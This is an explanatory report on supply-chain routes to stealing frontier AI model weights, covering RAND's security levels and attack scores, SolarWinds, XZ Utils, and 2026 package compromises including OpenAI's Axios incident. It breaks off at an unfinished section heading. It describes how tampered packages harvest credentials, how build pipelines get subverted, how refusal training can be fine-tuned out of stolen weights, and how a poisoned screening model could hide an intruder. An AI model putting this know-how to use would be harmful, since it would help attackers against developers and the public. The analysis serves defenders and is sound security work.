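# Supply-chain vulnerabilities as a route to stealing frontier AI model weights

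## Model weights, the attackers who want them and the levels of protection

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. Its most valuable product is its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without the company's knowledge or consent. The developer stores and protects them on chips that another firm designed, often in buildings it rents, and with software that thousands of outsiders wrote. A supplier is any party whose software, hardware, service or staff the developer relies on, including unpaid volunteers who maintain open-source code. Supply-chain vulnerabilities are weaknesses that reach the developer through its suppliers, and they can bring an attacker closer to the weights even when the developer's own security is good.

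### What a copy is worth

A large language model splits text into tokens (fragments of words, about four tokens to every three words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, until it produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in those tables are the model's weights. They start out random, and during training the developer's machines process an enormous body of text and adjust each weight slightly in whichever direction improves the prediction. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to disk in a file that holds nearly everything the model can do, though not in a form a person could read.

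To run the model, a thief needs computing power and the architecture as well as the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, suggests that neither is much of an obstacle. The architecture, which is the plan of what multiplies what and in which order, is a small amount of information that many engineers know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. The report gives an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens for computing power, against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old by now, but the gap between training and running costs makes the weights worth stealing, because a thief pays only to run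 the model and avoids the data collection, the research and the months of computing needed to train it.

So a copy of the weights carries nearly the full value of the model, but it does not include the developer's next model or the staff who will build it. A thief would also still need a data centre to serve millions of users.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM 5.2 to help investigate an intrusion into its own systems. GLM 5.2 is an "open-weight" model, meaning its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that none of the attacker's data left the company's environment because it ran the model on its own machines. A thief with stolen weights would have the same privacy, and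 the original developer would have no logs to read or account to close.

Stealing the weights bypasses the safeguards that operate on the developer's side, such as filters on questions and answers, usage limits and staff who look for abuse. Other safeguards are copied with the weights because they often reside there, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). One example is a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but anyone who can alter the weights can train this habit away with little computation. Low-rank adaptation, a common method for adapting models to new tasks, leaves a large table of numbers *W* unchanged and learns only a small correction, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two very thin tables. If *W* is 10,000 by 10,000, it holds 100 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 holds 160,000. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*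 (2024), no safety training then available withstood this kind of retraining, and a defence against the known methods would only lead attackers to look for new ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, warn that stolen weights may lack any of the developer's mitigations. The developer also cannot recall or patch a stolen copy.

Some models may not need strong protection. If a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model, theft costs the developer money but gives the thief little that wasn't already freely available. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge an active debate over which models, if any, need securing, and they exclude models whose weights are already public.

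### Where the weights go

The weights of a working model move between environments, which makes suppliers matter much more than they would if the file stayed in one secure place. RAND's framework covers five environments, all linked by storage: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment over the internet, and deployment on a customer's own premises.

Training, the first stage, produces the weights on thousands of accelerator chips working at once. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume if a machine fails, so by the end there may be many nearly finished copies of the weights. Many outsiders are involved in this stage: the chip designer, the factory that makes the chips, the makers of the servers and network equipment, the developers of the firmware (the low-level software inside each component), the operator of the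 building with its guards and repair technicians, and the maintainers of the open-source libraries that the training code uses. A cloud company often owns the machines.

The checkpoints and the final model then go into storage. If the developer rents that storage, the security of the files depends on the cloud company's staff and software, and the same company may also run the service that holds the encryption keys. Another vendor may supply the login system that controls which employees can open which files.

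Research is the least orderly stage. Staff load the model to retrain it, test it and examine its internals, and they want to work quickly with the newest tools. Outside evaluators and contractors may join in. Stray copies are a hazard at this stage. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route, and its experts gave that route the highest feasibility score for state attackers.

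Internal deployment lets the developer's own employees use the model, which means connecting the servers that run it to code repositories, chat systems and other office software, much of it from outside vendors. Serving customers spreads the weights further, over many machines and perhaps several data centres, some of them belonging to partners. Those machines have to answer requests at all hours, so the developer cannot disconnect them from the internet. With on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model, so attackers could also try to reach the weights through that organisation's suppliers.

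The chipmaker and the host are involved in almost every stage, so a developer that secures its research environment still depends on them for training and serving.

The size of frontier weights helps the defender. They can reach terabytes, according to RAND, so exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the victim's systems) takes time. Transferring two terabytes would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but about six months over one capped at one megabit per second. RAND recommends work on physical limits of this kind, although its interviewees argued heatedly over whether such caps are effective and whether legitimate work could continue under them.

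### Attackers and security levels

The vocabulary that developers, officials and journalists now use for this subject comes from the same 2024 report. Its team interviewed 32 people, including national-security personnel and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of them, and the team included a few advanced ones because several experts vouched for cases that never became public. One category is supply-chain attacks, most of which the experts judged feasible for criminal groups as well as states.

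Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Good password discipline, for example, does not protect a developer against a bribed technician. Nevo and colleagues argue that, in most cases, a single open route can be enough to compromise an organisation.

"Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, to show who can use which route. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

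| Attacker class | Comparable to | Matching level | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, access control, regular updates |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, external security reviews |
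| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with real access | SL3 | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of various trades, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
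| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, listed in the SL4 row, is hardware protection that keeps data encrypted and inaccessible to the host machine's software while it is in use. The benchmarks also include requirements for suppliers, and these get stricter with each level.

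The scale's wording is weaker at the top level. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The experts' feasibility scores assume a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, so a high score does not mean that the same attack would succeed against a hardened laboratory. The experts also agreed far more about the lower levels than about the upper ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever be a serious hurdle for an OC5 operation. Because such experienced people disagreed so widely, SL4 and SL5 are probably best treated as informed guesses about what would work.

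Since 2024, AI has also made the headcounts in the definitions harder to apply. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, September 2026) reported a claim by Anthropic that, if right, means a team's size no longer indicates what it can do. Three months later, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) described US officials' suspicions that hackers tied to China had used a tool that automates attacks and can target several organisations at once. The definitions can accommodate some of this because they cover operations *comparable to* ten or a hundred people, so one person with good enough tools might count as OC3. A state still has the advantage in legal cover, access to a country's telephone network and agents who can walk into a building.

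RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was not feasible either. The necessary measures might take about five years to develop, and reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since called for a national programme to reach SL5 and set out a plan in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, is working on the engineering. One of its leaders said in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), that the aim was to give American AI laboratories the option of SL5 within three years, and the group now works towards 2028 or 2029. It has begun with things that are slow to retrofit, such as buildings and hardware orders. The participants listed in the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*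 include data-centre operators and chip providers as well as the laboratories, which suggests that the laboratories cannot reach SL5 alone.

They are currently a long way off. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. That assessment came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, supported it, telling the Financial Times on the record that neither was fully at SL3. The best evidence may be Anthropic's August risk report. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, the company acknowledged in the report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders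 or state hackers using advanced methods, and added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. Companies seldom admit such weaknesses unless they are real, though the remark about other developers softens the admission.

### The public record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. The Financial Times story was about vulnerability and did not allege a theft. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate the abilities of its Claude models, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). However, replicating a model's abilities from its answers produces an imitation, and the weights stay on the developer's machines.

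Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in early 2023, and Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. RAND describes these as one known case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly. But they provide little evidence of what a determined intruder could do.

How reassuring the clean record is depends on the thief. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. RAND notes that state-sponsored attackers mostly stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts its team consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy agency that held a rival's weights would have good reason to use them in secret.

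Suppose, for illustration, that the public hears about one state theft in ten and that there are no false reports. Someone who initially put the chance that a state had stolen a frontier model at 50 per cent should lower it only to about 47 per cent after hearing nothing. Thefts by criminals are more likely to become public, because criminals want to sell what they take or boast about it. If nine in ten of their thefts came out, hearing nothing should lower the same initial estimate to about 9 per cent. The lack of reported thefts is therefore decent evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but nearly worthless as evidence about states. This is no reason to believe that a state theft has occurred, but it does mean that the risk has to be judged from other evidence, chiefly what attackers have already done to the same kinds of suppliers when they were after something else.

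## What counts as theft through a supplier

Theft through a supplier happens when an attacker gets closer to the weights by using something the developer trusts but does not control. Official definitions of a "supply chain attack" differ from this one and from each other, so an incident in one agency's figures may be missing from another's.

A supplier breach counts if it gives the attacker a useful step toward the weights, even if that step falls well short of stealing them. For example, breaking into the company that runs the developer's login system and stealing credentials for the research network counts, even if several more barriers protect the weights. Breaking into the developer's caterer and learning only employees' dietary preferences does not count, because that information doesn't help the attacker reach the weights.

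In this sense, a developer trusts a supplier if the developer's machines or staff accept the supplier's products or people without checking them, even if its security team has a low opinion of the supplier. For example, a developer trusts a software company if the developer's servers automatically install that company's signed updates, and it trusts a maintenance firm if its guards admit anyone with the firm's badge.

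Control comes in degrees. A developer can read open-source code and could in principle rewrite it, but until then it runs whatever the maintainers wrote. Many organisations don't know what they depend on. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the London innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cybersecurity centre GCSCC, found that 78 per cent of its workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The supporting survey had only 18 respondents, and the workshop drew on fields such as finance, transport and defence, so the figure is a weak guide to frontier developers.

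The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2021), defines a supply-chain attack narrowly, as a combination of at least two attacks, one on a supplier and another, through that supplier, on a customer. This definition excludes accidental flaws in purchased software. It also excludes malicious packages that attackers upload to public code libraries under familiar-sounding names, because uploading them doesn't involve breaching an existing supplier.

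American usage is broader. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *supply chain attack* as any incident in which an adversary exploits vulnerabilities in the target's supply network, which can include the target's own logistics department. Its entry for *SCRM* (supply chain risk management) is closer to ENISA's view and concerns implants or other vulnerabilities "inserted prior to installation". RAND's position is a little inconsistent, because Nevo and colleagues define supply-chain attacks as intentional but include Log4Shell, an accidental flaw in widely used logging software, among their examples.

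ENISA had good reason to be strict, because it was counting attacks to find a trend and loose counting would have distorted it. A developer, by contrast, needs to know which parts of its security depend on outsiders, so accidental flaws and lookalike packages both belong on its list. Its own logistics department doesn't, because the developer controls it.

### Flaws, compromises and chance victims

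A supplier flaw is an unintended weakness in something a supplier provides, while a supplier compromise is an attacker's control of a supplier's product, systems, credentials or staff. Either can let an intruder into a network, but they require different and sometimes opposite defences.

When a supplier's product has a flaw, the supplier wants to fix it, and the developer should install the fix as fast as it can. But when an attacker controls the supplier's update system, the update itself may carry the attack, and the customers who install it fastest are the first victims. Checking the digital signature doesn't help much, because it only confirms that the file was signed with the supplier's key, and an attacker who controls the signing system can produce a valid signature.

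Anyone who discovers a flaw can try to use it, but they still have to reach the flawed component, which may sit behind other defences. An attacker who tampers with a product can skip this step because the developer's own staff install it, often with the permissions it needs to work.

An attacker may use a flaw in a supplier's systems to take control of that supplier, then go after its customers. ENISA studied 24 supply-chain attacks reported between January 2020 and early July 2021 and found that in about 16 per cent of them, the attackers got into the supplier by exploiting a software vulnerability. In 66 per cent, the supplier either did not know how the attackers got in or did not say. It can be just as hard to tell whether a flaw was planted. A capable attacker who can edit a product's source code would be wise to make a planted flaw look like a programmer's mistake, and ENISA also mentions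 flaws that people thought were deliberate but later found to be honest mistakes.

Compromises also differ in whom the attacker targets. MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes two patterns. An attacker may send a tampered product only to chosen victims, or may send it to many customers and then pursue only a few. The second pattern suits a spy who wants one laboratory's weights and is willing to infect thousands of other companies to get them.

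A frontier developer can also be a chance victim. Suppose criminals tamper with a popular code library to steal cryptocurrency and passwords, and a machine at an AI laboratory downloads it. The criminals were not looking for weights and may never notice whose passwords they hold. But they could sell the passwords in bulk to a buyer who might check. They could also use what they have taken to tamper with another supplier's software, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* calls a "second-order" compromise.

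A mass compromise gives defenders more chances to detect it, because thousands of customers receive the same tampered file and any of them might notice and report it. If the supplier sends the file to only one laboratory, there may be nobody else to notice. However, a targeted attacker has to find out which suppliers the laboratory uses and how to single it out among their customers, while a mass attacker can compromise the laboratory without knowing anything about it.

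### RAND's supply-chain vectors

RAND's list of 38 attack vectors puts three under the heading of supply-chain attacks.

"Services and equipment the organization uses" is the broadest category. It includes computers, AI chips, operating systems, code repositories, chat and video-conferencing software, printers, security keys and the wiring in the walls. Much of this has nothing to do with AI, and some of it hardly looks like computing equipment. Nevo and colleagues cite a retailer whose attackers entered through its heating and ventilation system. They also report that, according to national security experts, low-tech infrastructure is full of such weaknesses.

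"Code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase" covers software that outsiders write and the developer builds into its own programs, such as libraries, packages and development tools. According to RAND, third-party code often makes up most of an organisation's code. The developer inherits any mistakes in that code, even if its own engineers make none.

"Vendors with access to information" covers suppliers that can see or reach a developer's data. Some have ongoing access, such as a company that hosts source code or one whose security tools scan it. Others get access for a particular job, such as configuring servers or managing cloud spending. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's network can take the developer's data from there, even if the two networks aren't connected.

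The vectors overlap. A code-hosting company, for example, is both a service the developer uses and a vendor with access to the developer's information. Adding the vectors' scores as if they were independent risks would count the same company twice.

RAND puts "intentional ML [machine learning] supply chain compromise" in a separate category of AI-specific vectors. The term means deliberately tampering with AI chips, data annotations, machine-learning software or a model itself. Nevo and colleagues call it a variation on the general supply-chain attack. They think it may take less skill at finding weaknesses, because security in machine-learning infrastructure is lax, but more knowledge of machine learning. They list the discovery of existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware as a separate vector, so in this part of the list they do distinguish flaws from compromises.

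RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5):

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code in the developer's own programs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Deliberate machine-learning supply-chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

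Each score from 1 to 5 covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from up to 20 per cent for a 1 to more than 80 per cent for a 5. RAND therefore estimates that a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding through the equipment or code a company uses, and that a state has a chance of more than 80 per cent. Attacks through vendors with access score lower for most types of attacker, probably because the attacker has to find a vendor that holds something useful and can take only what that vendor can reach.

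### What the scores measure

A 5 in the table means a more than 80 per cent chance of success against an average technology company at SL1. RAND's overview of SL1 lists only one supply-chain measure, reviewing the reputability of software before using it. Almost any frontier developer does more than that, so a 5 does not measure a state's chance against one.

RAND's scoring also counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more attacks have to follow. Running code on a random company device that has no useful permissions is not enough. The score does not account for the remaining barriers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has an 80 per cent chance of getting in through a supplier and must then get past three more barriers, with an even chance at each. Its chance of reaching the weights is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per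 cent. A vector can therefore deserve a 5 even when the theft as a whole is unlikely.

The scores can also understate the risk, because each describes a single operation. An attacker with a 20 per cent chance per attempt, the bottom of the band for a score of 2, has about a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a defence that stops one may stop the next. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Nevo and colleagues give other reasons why the scores may be too low, including that states reuse their tools, so another attack costs far less than building the tools did.

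When scoring, the experts had to consider whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that an attack is possible but unattractive, and it could become more attractive if weights became more valuable.

The experts' views on the three supply-chain vectors varied a lot. RAND calls the scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. As with the security levels, they agreed more about the weaker attackers, so the 4 for crime syndicates is probably more reliable than the 5s for states. For machine-learning compromise, however, most of the experts agreed that nobody could be confident of its feasibility. RAND also marked it as an attack whose nature could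 change very rapidly. Nevo reprinted the full list of vectors in the later plan for SL5 but gave no new scores, so the scores still reflect opinion in 2024.

The table's percentages don't apply to a frontier developer, so its ranking is the most useful part. Supplier attacks through equipment and code are as feasible for states as any other attack on RAND's list, and they are within reach of organised criminals.

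### Employees, distillation and poisoned data

Three other threats often come up in the same discussions and belong elsewhere.

When a developer's own employee sells the weights, the thief is someone the developer hired, whose permissions it set and whose work it could monitor. Nevo and colleagues treat insiders as a serious danger, and their experts broadly agreed. But the developer has more control over the remedies for insider theft than over a supplier's hiring.

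Distillation means sending a model a great many questions and training a new model on the answers. The attacker uses the public interface, as a customer would. RAND gives distillation scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. In a related attack, model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the actual weights from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrices, from several OpenAI models in this way. RAND's experts' opinions on the prospects for recovering a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Neither attack needs a supplier, but a supplier would be part of the route if an attacker took over a cloud partner that serves the model and switched off its limits on questions.

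Poisoning means planting misleading material in a model's training data. It can come through a supplier, and Plexal and GCSCC include it among the distinctive risks of the AI supply chain. But it normally changes how the model behaves without moving the weights, and RAND omits it because it is less likely to form part of a theft. Poisoning can contribute to theft, however, when the developer relies on a model for security. If a model that screens network traffic has been poisoned to ignore a particular intruder, the poisoning helps that intruder reach the weights.

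### Three invented cases

**A flaw in a purchased firewall.** A developer buys a firewall, the device that decides which traffic may enter its network, and an attacker uses a programming mistake by the manufacturer to reach the research machines. ENISA would not count this, since it excluded a very similar case in which attackers exploited outdated copies of a French company's monitoring software. Nobody had compromised the supplier in that case, and the flaws were unintentional. By the definition given at the start, however, the firewall case is theft through a supplier by way of a flaw, because the developer trusted the firewall to keep intruders out and had no control over how the manufacturer wrote its code.

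Suppose the manufacturer had issued a fix two months earlier and the developer never installed it. The flaw still came from the supplier, but the developer could have fixed it, so both are responsible. If an employee had instead left the firewall's control page open to the internet, the cause would be a configuration mistake, not a supplier flaw.

A definition restricted to deliberate attacks would also miss thefts by people who can exploit an unpatched flaw in a supplier's product but couldn't take over the supplier. RAND gives amateurs a score of 3 for exploiting flaws that already have a fix, but 1 for each of the supply-chain vectors.

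An attacker pays a technician at the firm that maintains the developer's servers to plug in a small device during a routine visit. This is a supplier compromise, even if the technician has no idea what is going on, because the attacker controls a member of the supplier's staff. RAND points out that a recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want, for instance by presenting the job as a paid trial of a new product.

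The case fits two of RAND's categories, and a crime syndicate's score depends heavily on which one is used. It gets a 4 under "bribes and cooperation" and a 2 under "vendors with access to information". The technician and the device are the same either way, so anyone using the scores to set priorities should look at what the technician can reach rather than at the category.

Theft by some contractors is closer to an insider threat than to theft through a supplier. If the technician worked full-time in the developer's building, on the developer's laptop, after passing its background checks, the developer would have nearly as much control over them as over an employee. The classification depends less on who employs the person than on who vets them, grants their access and monitors how they use it.

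**A cloud host under government orders.** A developer stores its weights with a cloud company, and the company's government orders it to hand over a copy and tell nobody. This involves no security flaw, break-in or disloyal employee. ENISA's definition fits this case badly because a lawful order is hard to describe as an attack on the supplier. Nevo and colleagues' account of supply-chain attacks does allow for it, since it mentions governments that require a supplier's help by law or have secret agreements with suppliers.

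A government order that makes a host hand over model weights should count as theft through a supplier. The developer trusted the host with the files, had no control over how it responded to the order, and has lost a copy, as it would have if someone had hacked the host. Some people will object to calling this "theft" when the order is legal, and whether the word applies may depend on whose law is used, but this makes no difference to the developer's security planning. If the government served the order on the developer instead, no supplier would be involved, and the developer would at least know about it.

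The scores are of little use when a government can compel the host to hand over the weights, because most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign government trying to take them in secret. To compel the host, a government needs jurisdiction over the company that holds the files, but none of the skills that separate OC4 from OC5. Nevo and colleagues warn that organisations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil.

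## Software dependencies, updates and build tools

Some outside code on a frontier developer's machines arrives as finished products. Much of the rest arrives as dependencies, the code a program needs to build or run, plus whatever that code needs in turn. Engineers fetch dependencies from public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. A one-line command finds, downloads and installs a package. The registries publish most packages without reviewing them, and the engineers who install them seldom read the code.

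### How a stranger's code gets to run

npm allows a package to include a script that runs during installation, because some packages have to compile a component or adjust their settings for a particular machine. The operating system gives the script the same permissions as the engineer who runs the install command, so the script can read any file the engineer can read and log in to any server the engineer can log in to without retyping a password.

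In May 2026 attackers used this feature to run code through tampered packages from TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building websites. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) warned everyone who had installed one that day to treat the machine as potentially compromised, even if they had not used the package. Other malicious packages run their code after installation. Mistral (2026) reported that a tampered version of its Python library ran hidden code when a program loaded the library. One malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python package for sending requests to many companies' AI models, added a file that Python reads every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM.

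The harm malicious code can do depends on its permissions. On a machine with no access to anything important, there is little to steal. But an engineer's laptop usually holds credentials, such as passwords, login keys and tokens (strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords). Most of the malware in the 2026 cases was built to collect them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists cloud keys, database passwords and the keys engineers use to log in to remote servers as targets. A researcher's key to the system that stores the weights could be nearly as useful to a thief as the weights themselves, unless another barrier prevented its use from outside.

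Indirect dependencies multiply the number of strangers whose code a program relies on. If a program uses ten packages, each of those needs ten more, and each of those needs another ten, an engineer who chose ten packages has installed up to 1,110. If every package had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being taken over by an attacker in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one takeover would be about 0.1 per cent for the ten chosen packages and about 10 per cent for all 1,110. LiteLLM's developers warned that people could have received malicious versions of the package indirectly, because some tools for building AI agents install it automatically.

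A system's exposure to a malicious dependency also depends on how often it fetches updates. Many programs fetch the newest version of a dependency rather than a particular one. If a malicious version stays on a registry for three hours, it will reach every system that fetches the newest version hourly, but only about 2 per cent of those that do so once a week at a random time. Build pipelines, the automated systems that turn source code into tested, signed and released software, fetch most often.

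A build pipeline is an attractive target because it installs a lot of outside code, runs unattended many times a day, and often holds the credentials for signing and publishing the finished product. An attacker who controls it can change what customers receive without changing the source code that the company's engineers read.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if the file did, and combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but a publisher can still sign a malicious file, by mistake or on purpose.

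In 2020, the American software company SolarWinds unknowingly distributed malicious code in Orion, its network-monitoring product. Orion often holds credentials for equipment across a whole organisation. Intruders had been inside SolarWinds' systems since at least September 2019, and they planted a program on the machines that built Orion. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original afterwards, so engineers reading the source code would have found nothing wrong. The company's normal process then signed the resulting software, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

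The tampered updates to SolarWinds' Orion software began to go out in March 2020. The hidden code did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, then disguised its messages as ordinary Orion traffic. Of the 18,000 customers that received the updates, the attackers went on to exploit about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to the White House. Nobody raised the alarm until December, when FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the code while investigating a break-in of its own. FireEye had noticed the break-in because someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's login. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

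The attackers wanted government and corporate secrets, not AI models. But Microsoft, which found tampered Orion files on its own network, reported that the intruders had viewed some of its source code and downloaded part of it. This is a worrying precedent for AI developers because source code, like model weights, is kept in files that a technology company tries to stop outsiders from copying. The damage elsewhere was limited because the attackers could use an infected Orion server only after it contacted them over the internet, which a server with no outside connection could not do.

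The attack on XZ Utils, discovered in 2024, took more than two years to carry out. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in nearly every version of Linux, the operating system on most servers. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone and unpaid. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. During 2022, other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan gradually gained permission to approve changes and publish releases, and in February 2024 published a version with a hidden way into the machines that ran it.

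The real target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't itself use XZ Utils, but some Linux distributors had modified it to load another library, which loaded part of XZ Utils. This exposed OpenSSH, one of the most carefully reviewed programs, to a package its developers had never chosen.

Checking the signature on this release would only have confirmed that Jia Tan published it. Reading the public source code would not have been enough either, because a crucial piece of the attack was only in the packaged release. The backdoor worked only for someone with the attacker's secret key, so testing whether unauthorized logins succeeded would not have revealed it.

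Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, came across the malicious code because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release and more than two years after Jia Tan's first contributions. The release had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run. If the code had run a little faster, the release might well have reached the stable editions too.

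Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Two years of helpful work for a single chance at an attack suggests an organisation with money and time, though AI may be making such work cheaper. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2026 that AI systems can carry out supply-chain attacks in simulations.

### The package compromises of 2026

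Five compromises in 2026 directly affected companies that build or serve AI models, as users of the tampered package or as its publisher.

| Date | Package | What the attackers took over | How long it was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | LiteLLM, two versions | Probably a maintainer's PyPI account | About 40 minutes, by the company's count |
| 31 March | Axios, two versions | A lead maintainer's npm account | A few hours |
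| 11 May | TanStack, 84 versions of 42 packages | The project's release pipeline | Hours, although a researcher reported it within about half an hour |
| 11–12 May | Mistral's npm and PyPI libraries | A developer's device | A few hours |
| 21 October | LiteLLM, one version | The company's code repositories and release pipeline | Just under two hours on PyPI |

The 40-minute figure may be too low. LiteLLM also warned in its notice that anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours might be affected.

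Outsiders caught several of these attacks before the publishers did. TanStack said it had no alerts of its own and learned of the compromise from a third party. It also thought it was lucky that the malicious code broke the project's automated tests, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. npm's rules then prevented TanStack from withdrawing most of the packages itself, because other packages depended on them.

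An attacker who controls a maintainer's account can also interfere with warnings about the attack. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the March release to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how the owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

Detection within a few hours, though much better than nine months, is a poor guide to how long someone stealing weights could stay hidden. The 2026 malware mostly took whatever it could from every machine it reached, and security companies scan the public registries for that behaviour. The attackers behind SolarWinds and XZ Utils were careful to do very little on most machines. Known detection times also exclude any attacks that haven't been found.

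A rule that holds back every new package for a few days would have kept out all five of the 2026 compromises. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds update, which circulated for months, and it also delays security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) argues that this delay is becoming more dangerous, because attackers with AI agents can study a published fix and quickly work out how to exploit the flaw in unpatched systems.

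### OpenAI and the Axios library

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, unrelated to the news site of the same name. SecurityWeek reports that it has more than 100 million downloads a week. Google linked the campaign behind the March attack to a North Korean group, according to the news site's *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026).

On 31 March an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions of Axios. The job was part of the process that signs the company's macOS apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and it had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake. The job identified an outside component by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by an exact version, and it set no minimum age for new packages.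 As a result, anyone who could publish a new version of Axios could in effect run code with access to OpenAI's signing certificate.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran the code and loaded the certificate. It still replaced the certificate, which a thief could have used to make a counterfeit ChatGPT or Codex app that appeared to come from OpenAI. Apple's notarisation, a separate check on Mac software, gave some further protection. OpenAI had stopped new notarisations under the old certificate, so a Mac would block a new counterfeit by default.

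The certificate alone would not have given an attacker the weights, because it doesn't unlock any storage. The attacker would also have had to persuade someone with access to install the counterfeit software, then get past any barriers between that person's machine and the weights. A fake coding tool would be a good lure, though, and engineers at other AI companies could install it as well as OpenAI's staff. In that case, OpenAI would be the compromised supplier.

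### OpenAI and TanStack

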